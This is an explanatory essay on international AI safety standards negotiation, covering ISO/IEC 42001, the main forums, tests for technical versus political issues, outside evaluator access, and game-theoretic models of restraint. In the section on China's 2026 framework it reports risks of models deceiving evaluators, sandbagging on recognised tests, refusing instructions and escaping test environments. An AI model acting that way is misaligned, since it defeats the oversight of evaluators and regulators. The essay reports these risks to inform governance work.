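# How states negotiate AI safety standards, and which issues are technical or political

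## What an AI safety standard is and where states negotiate one

An AI safety standard is a document that sets out how organisations should build, test or manage AI systems to reduce harm. A recognised body publishes it after its members agree on the text. The main international committee for these standards first met in Beijing in April 2018. Governments now also negotiate over AI safety in many other places, including a network of state testing institutes, leaders' summits, United Nations meetings and direct talks between the United States and China. A standards committee may spend three years on a fifty-page document with numbered clauses that an auditor can check, while a summit may produce a two-page statement of shared concerns.

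People who follow these negotiations often claim that narrow technical groups make progress while broad political talks stall. Testing this claim requires knowing what each forum produces, but people use the word "standard" for almost all of it.

### Standards and their neighbours

The narrow definition comes from Guide 2 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), quoted in Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* It says that a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Consensus here means that no important interested party keeps opposing the text on a point of substance, which is less than unanimity. The last step in ISO and IEC is a vote, so one unhappy country can't stop a text, as it could in forums where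 governments adopt a text only if nobody objects.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli define a standard more broadly, as any rule from an expert body that prescribes, in law or just in practice, the quality of a product or procedure. Their definition includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities. Roberts and Ziosi reject it because it covers too many kinds of document to compare. The narrow definition is also more useful for asking what countries have agreed.

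ISO/IEC 42001, which lays down how an organisation should manage its AI work, is a standard in this sense. A technical specification goes into more detail and sets out exactly what to measure or build. ISO/IEC TS 12791 is an example, with statistical metrics for bias in an AI system and methods for treating it. (Confusingly, ISO and IEC also use "Technical Specification" as a label for a document with less formal backing than a full standard, often because the technology hasn't settled. TS 12791 fits both meanings.)

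A regulation is law, and a state can punish those who break it; the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. A political declaration is not legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, stated a shared concern about the most capable models and promised to keep talking. In *Technical Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expected a patchwork of principles and standards to emerge instead of a single global treaty, and a patchwork is roughly what exists.

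### Standards that connect things and standards that limit harm

An interoperability standard lets products, tests or organisations work together. Railway gauge is the usual example, since a train can't cross from one gauge to another. An externality standard, such as a cap on factory emissions, limits the harm one actor's conduct does to others. Roberts and Ziosi take the distinction from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international governance, who subdivide both types.

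Some interoperability standards connect machines, and others ease dealings between organisations. AI has a few of both. ISO/IEC 19941 covers interoperability in cloud computing, and ITU-T Y.3176, from the International Telecommunication Union, helps engineers fit AI into networks. Ready-made "responsible AI" licences ease dealings between organisations by spelling out the terms for sharing a model or dataset.

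Abbott and Snidal distinguish physical externalities, where conduct harms someone directly, from policy externalities, where one jurisdiction's law affects people in another. EU rules that companies end up following worldwide are the standard example of a policy externality.

Most AI safety standards belong on the externality side. One company's language model doesn't need to connect to another's, so there has been little demand for connecting standards except for open-source models. Governments worry that a model might help someone attack a power grid, or that it might reject job applicants because of their names. These harms often fall on people who are neither the developer nor the paying customer.

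The distinction between safety standards and interoperability standards isn't clear-cut, though. A bank may want its supplier to hold a 42001 certificate mainly because one certificate replaces several audits. For the bank, the standard works as an interoperability standard, whatever its text is about. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "regulatory interoperability" to mean deliberate overlap between countries' rules, and a standard about harm can supply that overlap. A common format for reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests would be an interoperability standard with a safety purpose.

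The distinction between interoperability and externality standards matters most after publication. Companies adopt interoperability standards with little prompting because compatible products sell better, whereas an externality standard costs the adopter money and mostly benefits others. The 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed about AI standards reported low adoption overall, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. No public dataset records who has adopted which standard, so this finding relies on insiders' accounts.

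### How a voluntary document gains force

Standards are voluntary. ISO (2023) sells its standard 42001 for 225 Swiss francs, but no company has to buy or apply it. The pressure to comply comes from outside the standard.

The most direct way for a legislature to make a voluntary standard binding is to name it in a law. A gentler method is presumption of conformity, in which the law states a general requirement and a company that follows a designated standard is presumed to meet it unless an authority shows otherwise. The company may choose another route, but it must then show that it meets the requirement. The AI Act works this way. The European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the detailed standards, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is running late. Many of its documents derive from ISO/IEC texts. A European standard brings the presumption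 only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Trade law pushes governments, rather than companies, to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standards as a basis for it, where these exist or are nearly finished. Roberts and Ziosi describe members as "encouraged" to do so, but the treaty's use of "shall" makes it an obligation. If a member's regulation follows the standard and pursues a legitimate aim, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and other members have to rebut that presumption.

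The exception is wide. A member may depart from an international standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means to a legitimate objective, and the agreement's list of objectives includes national security and human health or safety. The rule still has some force. In the *Sardines* case of 2002, Peru successfully challenged a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard allowed the name for others. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the complaining country had to prove that the standard was good enough for Europe's aims, and that Peru had done so.

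The trade rule is probably weaker for AI than it looks. The agreement covers goods, and most people reach a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) as an online service. A government that wants stricter safety rules can also argue, with some justification, that a standard about management paperwork is an inappropriate way to stop a dangerous model. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a losing state can stall a ruling by appealing it. Roberts and Ziosi note that the exceptions let national rules diverge in practice, and nothing suggests AI would be different.

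The remaining pressure to follow a standard comes from the market. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets a standard, and the company can show the certificate to customers. In some industries, a few dominant buyers demand certificates, which pushes the whole supply chain to comply. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this carries over to AI, because so many sectors use the same general-purpose models that no group of buyers has comparable power. Contracts can also require companies to meet a standard, especially government procurement contracts, which ASPI lists alongside regulations and trade agreements as places where standards end up.

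The optimistic view has a good precedent. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, pointed out that international standards bodies had used mechanisms of this kind to spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. But he also thought market forces were too weak to spread standards for fundamental research, which is far removed from any sale. Many of the risks people fear from frontier models begin at that stage, during training and internal testing, before customers are involved.

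### ISO/IEC 42001 from proposal to publication

The committee that developed 42001 is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Participating members must vote, while observing members can follow the work and comment.

At its Tokyo meeting in October 2019, the committee set up an advisory group on a possible management standard for AI, and in April 2020 it approved a study justifying one, according to its own history (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). *ISO/IEC NP 5394 Information Technology*, the British standards body BSI's copy of the formal proposal, already suggested that governments could use certification against the standard as a basis for regulating many sectors at once.

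The text then went through the usual stages. The thresholds below come from the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for all such committees.

1. Proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve a new project, and in a committee of this size at least five must promise to work on it. SC 42 completed the approval on 26 August 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2022), and gave the project to its working group on foundational standards, with an editor from Canada.
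2. Drafting. Experts write working drafts, and the committee then circulates a committee draft for comment. It moves on when it reaches consensus; where there is doubt, a two-thirds vote can be enough.
3. Enquiry. Every national member of ISO and IEC may now vote and comment, including those outside the committee. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. The AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page dates this draft to 9 November 2022, and the British window for comments closed on 2 January 2023.
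4. Final vote. The same thresholds apply, and members can no longer change the substance. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), gives a voting period of eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2023.
5. Publication, which IEC (2023) dates to 18 December 2023.

From approval of the project to publication took just under three years and four months, or a little over four years counting from Tokyo.

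The quarter rule makes it possible to block a draft. SC 42 had 35 participating members in 2022. If only those 35 had voted on a draft, nine votes against would have blocked it. The United States and China could not have done that even together, but the EU's member states could have, since they held 15 of the 35 seats. Smaller decisions also pass despite objections. The resolutions of the committee's October 2024 meeting include one on a later publication date, with the United Kingdom's objection noted underneath (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

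Members agreed that an organisation conforming to 42001 must have an AI policy, assess and treat its risks, assess the impact of its systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The drafters chose not to prescribe how to do these things, so each organisation can pick methods that suit it. The standard sets no pass mark for a model and no capability at which development has to stop. These omissions make it easy to apply to a hospital or a software firm, and they avoid the questions countries would be most likely to fight over. The success of 42001 is therefore decent evidence that SC 42 can finish a standard, but much weaker evidence that it could finish one that sets such limits.

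The other complaint is that standards bodies are too slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the enquiry draft of 42001, when the structure of the text was already in place. In July 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the heads of standards organisations that the typical development cycle was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies should handle settled "trailing-edge" matters and leave detailed specifications for new technology to faster institutions. Their case study is about fairness in language models, and they don't claim that it represents all of AI, but the dates of 42001 fit their argument.

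Work continued after ISO and IEC published 42001. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in July 2024. The companion standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, reached the publication stage only in July 2025. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) shows that JTC 21 sent 42001 out for enquiry in Europe in November 2025, and that the Slovenian edition of the resulting European standard came out in May 2026, nearly two and a half years after ISO and IEC finished.

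### The main forums

A technical body is one whose members take part as experts and whose mandate is limited to methods, evidence or specifications. The standards committees and the network of AI institutes are technical bodies in this sense. The other entries in the table are political, including the G7 framework, which is a political agreement that companies carry out.

| Forum | Who sits there | How it decides | What it produces | Does it bind? |
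|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies: 35 participating and 15 observing in 2022, with the US, China and Russia participating | One vote per country, with the thresholds above | Standards, technical specifications, technical reports | No, unless a law or contract refers to them |
| ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union | 194 member states, plus companies and universities | Consensus in study groups; member states get a formal say on texts with regulatory weight | "Recommendations", its name for standards | No, unless national law adopts them |
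| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Standards bodies of 34 European countries, including some outside the EU | Consensus in drafting, then a weighted national vote | European standards, some at the European Commission's request | National bodies must adopt them; companies may choose, with presumption of conformity once the EU cites the standard |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the network of AI institutes) | Government institutes or offices; founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Agreement among members | Joint evaluations (structured tests of AI models) and shared notes on method | No |
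| G7 reporting framework | G7 governments agreed it, the OECD runs it, companies report | Agreement among governments; each company decides whether to take part | Companies' published answers to a common questionnaire | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society attending | Discussion, without a vote on rules | A summary by the co-chairs | No |
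| US–China AI dialogue | Officials of the two governments | Both must agree | An incident channel and further talks | No binding text announced |

The US–China dialogue is the newest of these. The United States announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026).

The "No" entries in the last column cover different situations. A UN co-chairs' summary contains nothing a court or a buyer could apply. An ISO standard is also voluntary when published, but a regulator can cite it from then on. ITU-T's texts could be used in the same way, though ASPI found in April 2024 that ITU's AI work ran mostly through focus groups, which do preparatory research and have no mandate to write standards.

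Membership doesn't follow the usual diplomatic lines. China was not a founder of the network of AI institutes, and neither China nor the United States has a vote in JTC 21, but the two work together in SC 42. An American chairs that committee and the American National Standards Institute manages it, while a Chinese expert leads its working group on computational approaches. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) lists a Chinese and an American editor for a specification on measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers, and another Chinese editor for one on the controllability of automated AI systems. Both countries also continue to take part in the parent committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists China, Russia and the United States among the members at its plenary in São Paulo in May 2026. ISO's president told the July 2025 panel that a third of SC 42's members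 come from developing countries, though membership doesn't cover the cost of sending experts.

Not all of this is negotiation between states in the strict sense. Delegates to ISO and IEC committees act under mandates from their national standards bodies, some of which are not part of government. China's is a state agency, but the American one is a private non-profit whose members include companies, so the person voting for the United States in SC 42 doesn't speak for the White House.

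## What makes an issue technical or political

When people call an issue "technical", they may mean that it needs expertise, that it has a right answer, or that it matters too little for ministers to care. A diplomat would probably describe the management procedures in ISO/IEC 42001 as technical and a pass mark for models, which the standard doesn't include, as political. Setting a pass mark takes plenty of expertise but has no right answer, so it is technical in the first sense but not the second.

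### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these senses.

1. Could shared evidence settle the issue? If both sides would accept the result of the same experiment, the issue is technical in this respect. Whether a model refuses fewer dangerous requests in Swahili than in English is an example. The evidence does have to be shared, because a result that only one government can see won't persuade the others.
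2. Do states gain unevenly from the answer? Two formats for reporting test results may work equally well, but the country whose laboratories already use one of them saves money if everyone adopts it.
3. Does the answer require a choice between values? Stricter filters on a chatbot prevent some harm and also block some legitimate speech. Researchers can measure both effects, but the measurements don't tell a government how much of one to give up for the other.
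4. Does the answer move authority or expose sensitive information? An agreement might let a foreign body delay a product, or oblige a company to open its training records to people who could pass them to a rival.

An issue is more technical if the answer to the question about evidence is yes, and more political if the answer to any of the other questions is yes. The answers are matters of degree, and for most AI safety issues they conflict.

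### Five issues under the four tests

The table applies the tests to five issues that negotiators face. The entries are judgements, and a negotiator could dispute several of them.

| Issue | Could shared evidence settle it? | Uneven gains? | Choice between values? | Authority or secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of model safeguards in several languages | Mostly | Slight | Little, once testers agree on what is harmful | Little, unless the requests concern weapons |
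| Computing-power threshold that triggers duties | The counting, yes; where to draw the line, no | Yes | Some | Yes, if outsiders check the count |
| Level of acceptable risk | Only the size of the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an outside body applies it |
| Definition of harmful output | Hardly | Some | Yes | Yes, since it affects control over speech |
| Outside evaluator's access to training | Partly | Yes | Little | Yes |

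Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse. To test them in several languages, testers write harmful requests, translate them, put them to the model and count how often it helps. Another institute with the same requests and model can repeat the count. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests need knowledge of many languages and cultures, which also gives countries a reason to share the work. Choosing the requests can be political. Few governments would object to including a request for help with a phishing email, but they could disagree about a request for a rude joke about the king, since telling the joke could be a crime in Thailand and would bother almost nobody in Denmark.

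A computing-power threshold looks technical because engineers can estimate the computation used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

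These thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and choosing between them is partly a political decision. Research can show how closely computing power tracks dangerous abilities, but a government still has to decide how many harmless models it will burden to catch a dangerous one. The higher threshold would probably exempt more Chinese developers than American ones, since US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. Someone also has to verify how much computing power developers use. Bucknall and colleagues describe the methods for doing so as nascent, and they warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems.

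Governments can also keep a threshold secret. World Journal's *白宮閉門會議敲定「AI監督框架」全球關注*, which relays reporting by Axios, describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that classifies both the tests of models' advanced cyber abilities and the threshold for which models the order covers. Officials share these with developers and researchers only where they think it appropriate. Foreign experts who aren't allowed to see the threshold can't help improve it.

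The level of acceptable risk is political even in industries with good data. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the limit of tolerable risk at one death a year per thousand workers and one per ten thousand members of the public. The tenfold difference reflects a judgement about who chooses a risk and who benefits from it, not a scientific finding. For AI, experts don't agree even on the size of the risk. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), but many researchers would put it far lower. A country with no frontier developer bears some of that risk but gets little of the profit, so it has reason to want a stricter limit than the United States or China.

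Chinese and American lists of harmful AI output overlap but differ. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document from September 2026, covers unlawful content that threatens the state's ideological security, as well as "cognitive warfare". According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, American documents on AI risk have no such entries. Evidence helps only once harmful output has been defined, when researchers can measure whether two graders apply the definition in the same way. Fairness standards, such as the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb for comparing hiring rates between groups, have the same difficulty.

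Governments and companies disagree about giving evaluators access to a model's training because of what the evaluators would see and what power they would have. Hardly anyone objects on moral grounds to finding faults in a model before release, and researchers could test whether access helps by comparing what evaluators find with and without it.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Bucknall and colleagues studied the narrower question of which areas of technical AI safety rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate in without too much danger to national security. They looked for four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful capabilities, or help a rival catch up. It might also expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding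 a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
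| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as a common definition of an "AI incident", ranked best because they mostly record what all sides already know. Verification mechanisms, which confirm claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, ranked close behind. The main worry with these is that a partner could build in a way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

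Shared infrastructure did worse, because a computing cluster for safety research can also be used for other work. Evaluations carry a less obvious danger. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers use techniques that bring out its full abilities, and developers can use the same techniques to improve a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have this in their standing instructions.

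The paper's ratings are based on argument, not on a survey of officials or an experiment. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, which is a weakness in a paper about what both sides would find risky. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation for later work and doesn't claim to have found the best areas for it.

Bucknall and colleagues' criteria cover uneven gains and sensitive information but leave out values and most questions of authority. This explains why protocols have the lowest risk in every column, even though Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols could become more politicised than the other areas because states may turn them into binding rules. Rivals may therefore fail to agree on a protocol even when they can discuss it safely.

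The evaluations that are safest for rival states to share may be the hardest to define. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could protect their secrets by sharing tests of whether models produce false or biased content and leaving out tests of whether they help with cyberattacks. But the United States and China would find it much easier to agree that an attack on a hospital's computers is harmful than to agree on which statements about Taiwan are false.

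Engineers can sometimes make an issue less political. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with a resolution that the members set in advance, so the host knows how much the visitor can see. Researchers have early prototypes of a similar approach for AI, which lets a tester evaluate a model while the test data stays private.

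### Agreement on risks, disagreement on inspectors

In September 2026, Chinese standards officials and American developers described some of the same dangers within days of each other. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that deliberately did worse after recognising a test, and of others that broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It also raises the possibility that AI improves itself in ways people can't foresee or control.

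Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay with similar concerns. He proposed, among other things, that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, and would check whether the company follows its own safety practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

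Anthropic has started to embed outside evaluators. The first team comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers got company laptops and office space, and METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. In November 2026, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

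OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised.

China's approach also has outside checks. Li Yangchun, a researcher at a state institute that helped to draft the framework, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. But the framework is nonbinding guidance, and Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to monitor a model during training. Zhao described the main difference as who gets access and when. China's binding rules on generative AI do let regulators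 inspect training data and algorithms. However, those rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, so they may not cover a model that a company only uses internally or only releases for download.

This comparison is uneven because it sets a state-backed Chinese document against an American company's idea. The US government hasn't required embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary. Zhao also noted that Amodei pairs his safety plan with tighter limits on chip sales to China, so Beijing is likely to weigh the plan's effect on competition as well as on safety.

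None of these schemes would let a foreign government's inspector in. METR is an American organisation working inside an American company, and secrecy has limited what even METR could publish. When METR separately reviewed how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

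A foreign government can therefore read METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. How much AI speeds up AI research is a factual question, about as technical as an issue can be by the evidence test. States still can't settle it among themselves while the evidence is secret.

### Classification as a bargaining move

When an issue is technical by one test and political by another, negotiators have some freedom to choose the label, and the label affects who decides. A "technical" issue goes to a committee of experts, which favours countries and companies that can afford to send many of them. A "political" issue goes to ministers, often in a forum where a single state can block the result. A state that calls an issue a matter of national security can refuse to discuss it at all.

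For example, TC260 lists export controls as a safety risk, under computing infrastructure and near hardware backdoors, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials defend the same controls as a security measure. A Chinese delegate can therefore raise export controls wherever states discuss AI safety, and an American delegate can reply that the meeting has no mandate to discuss security measures.

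China's foreign ministry also took a position on the choice of forum. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to the warnings from American AI researchers by calling for a global framework with the United Nations in the main role, ETV Bharat reported. Under this proposal, the pace of frontier development is an issue for every country. Amodei's plan would instead have democratic governments and their companies coordinate among themselves first, and would combine talks with China with continued export controls.

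The labels may still be sincere. Export controls do interrupt the supply of chips, and publishing a test of cyber abilities might help an attacker. McCandlish gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for Anthropic's redactions, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more. Negotiators can ask which of the four tests a label rests on, and whether part of the issue would pass the others.

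### The case for leaving issues to experts

The belief that experts can agree where politicians can't has a respectable history. Its best-known form is functionalism, which the Romanian-born British scholar David Mitrany set out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He argued that states should build peace by handing particular tasks, such as running railways or shipping, to international bodies designed for each task. In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas added an account of how networks of experts, which he called epistemic communities, influence governments. Members of an epistemic community share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, a policy project and, less often noticed, a set of values.

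Mitrany's argument depends on some tasks being separable from struggles over power. Ernst Haas, Peter Haas's father, objected in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) that no clean separation exists and that governments cooperate on a task when it serves their interests. Access to AI training supports his objection, because granting it exposes secrets. A functionalist can reply that negotiators should divide issues into parts, so that experts could agree on how to count computing power, for example, while governments argue about the threshold. This reply is fairly strong, but it separates only part of each issue from politics, and the part left to governments is usually the one they were fighting over.

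Mitrany also thought that the nature of a task shows which powers a body needs, so states wouldn't have to bargain over its design. Yet Chinese officials and Anthropic looked at similar risks and designed different inspections. Still, a task does rule out some designs. For example, an inspection that begins only at public launch can't catch a model that breaks out of a test environment months earlier. But several designs remain, and each gives power to different people.

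Experts from different countries must also be able to reach the same answer. Peter Haas's account works best for a field with settled methods, and AI safety isn't one yet. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. A community with shared values may also agree partly because people with other values never joined it. But Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a group based in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over framing and priorities, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Bucknall and colleagues also report that researchers in the two countries collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair. It seems realistic for experts to agree on which dangers to study, but much less so for them to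 agree on how large those dangers are.

Governments then have to listen to the experts. Peter Haas argued that they turn to experts when they are uncertain about a problem and about their own interests in it. The objection is that governments pick the experts and stop deferring to them once they see what they could lose. Washington's classified tests fit this pattern. Haas would reply that he never thought influence was automatic, since experts gain it by getting into positions where officials rely on them. But his account implies that expert influence is weakest when the stakes are highest and clearest, as they increasingly are for frontier AI.

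Even if experts agree and governments listen, it doesn't follow that experts should decide. An engineer has no better claim than anyone else to say how many deaths are acceptable. The usual reply is that ministers should set the level of risk and experts should work out how to meet it. This is sensible, but experts' choices can change what the ministers' decision means. Suppose ministers let a model pass if testers get harmful help on no more than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and a certain model gives such help 1 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt. If testers try each request once, the expected failure rate is 1 per cent and the model will normally pass. If they try each request 100 times and count any success, the expected rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and the model fails. The seemingly technical choice of how many attempts to make therefore determines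 whether the company can release the model.

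## Why some rules are easy to agree and others need enforcement

Two governments may disagree about how many times a tester should try each dangerous request. Once they agree on a number, neither gains much by using a different one, because it could no longer compare its results with the other's. A promise not to release models that fail the test is harder to keep, because a government can give its own companies a head start by quietly letting them break the promise while foreign companies keep it.

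Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why only some of these agreements need enforcement. The payoffs in the two games below are invented for illustration. A higher number means a state likes the outcome more.

### Choosing a test protocol

States A and B each choose between test protocols P and Q. A's institute has built its tools around P, and B's around Q. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

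| | B uses P | B uses Q |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses P** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Q** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both states have adopted P, B would still prefer that both use Q, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. A has even less reason to leave. The same is true with the roles reversed if both have adopted Q, so either agreement lasts without inspectors or penalties. This is a coordination problem, in which everyone wants a common rule and nobody gains by leaving it once it is chosen. The states also have a distributive conflict because they disagree about which acceptable rule to choose.

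That conflict can still do damage. Suppose the two states have to choose without talking, and A picks P with probability p. B then expects 2p from choosing P and 3(1 − p) from choosing Q, which are equal when p is 0.6. By the same reasoning, B picks Q with probability 0.6. If both play this way, they choose the same protocol only 48 per cent of the time, and each expects a payoff of 1.2. Either would do better by agreeing to the other's preferred protocol and getting 2, so a committee that picks a protocol helps even the state that loses the vote.

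### Keeping a promise to hold back

Suppose two states, A and B, promise not to train models beyond a certain level of ability until better safeguards exist. Each can hold its developers to that limit or let them exceed it.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A gets more by racing whatever state B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of an enforcement problem, in which each party gains by breaking a rule that the others keep.

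States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can threaten to retaliate. Suppose each state shows restraint until it discovers a breach by the other, then races forever. The discount factor d is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a patient state that expects the relationship to last. The number of periods before the other state discovers a breach is k.

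A state that keeps the promise gets 3 in every period, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A state that breaks it gets 4 for k periods and 2 from then on, which is worth

4(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + 2dᵏ/(1 − d).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a state gains per period from a breach while it stays hidden. The denominator is the drop in that state's payoff once the other state retaliates. The threat of retaliation is believable because a state whose rival is racing gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back.

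| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If two states both have d = 0.7 and discovery takes one period, a state that breaks the promise gains 1 and then loses the equivalent of 2.33 in cooperation, so neither breaks it. If discovery takes three periods and the states' goals and patience stay the same, the gain rises to 2.19 and the loss falls to 1.14, so both states race.

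### How much detection is enough

With these payoffs, the formula means that the other state must discover a breach before discounting halves the value of the future. For a government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, this halving takes about six and a half years, so even slow intelligence work would deter it. Restraint also holds when detection is uncertain, as long as inspectors' chance q of finding a breach in each period is at least (1 − d)/d. With d at 0.9, a chance of about 11 per cent per period is enough, which supports the case for spot checks.

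These figures are probably too optimistic for AI. If there is also a 30 per cent chance each year that technical change makes the agreement irrelevant, the yearly discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a breach must be detected within 18 months. The formula also assumes that a state that breaks the agreement loses its whole advantage once the other state responds. If its head start raises its payoff in the race that follows from 2 to 2.5 per period, dᵏ must be at least two-thirds. If the head start raises that payoff to 3, only instant detection would work.

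Measurement is therefore a political issue as well as a technical one. Good measurement makes results comparable under a shared test protocol, where there is no cheating to catch, but a promise of restraint is only worth making if states can check that others are keeping it. With a reliable count of computing power, they could detect a forbidden training run while it is under way, whereas a test at public launch would come too late. States also need a clear definition of a breach, because it is hard to justify retaliation when the other side can plausibly deny the accusation.

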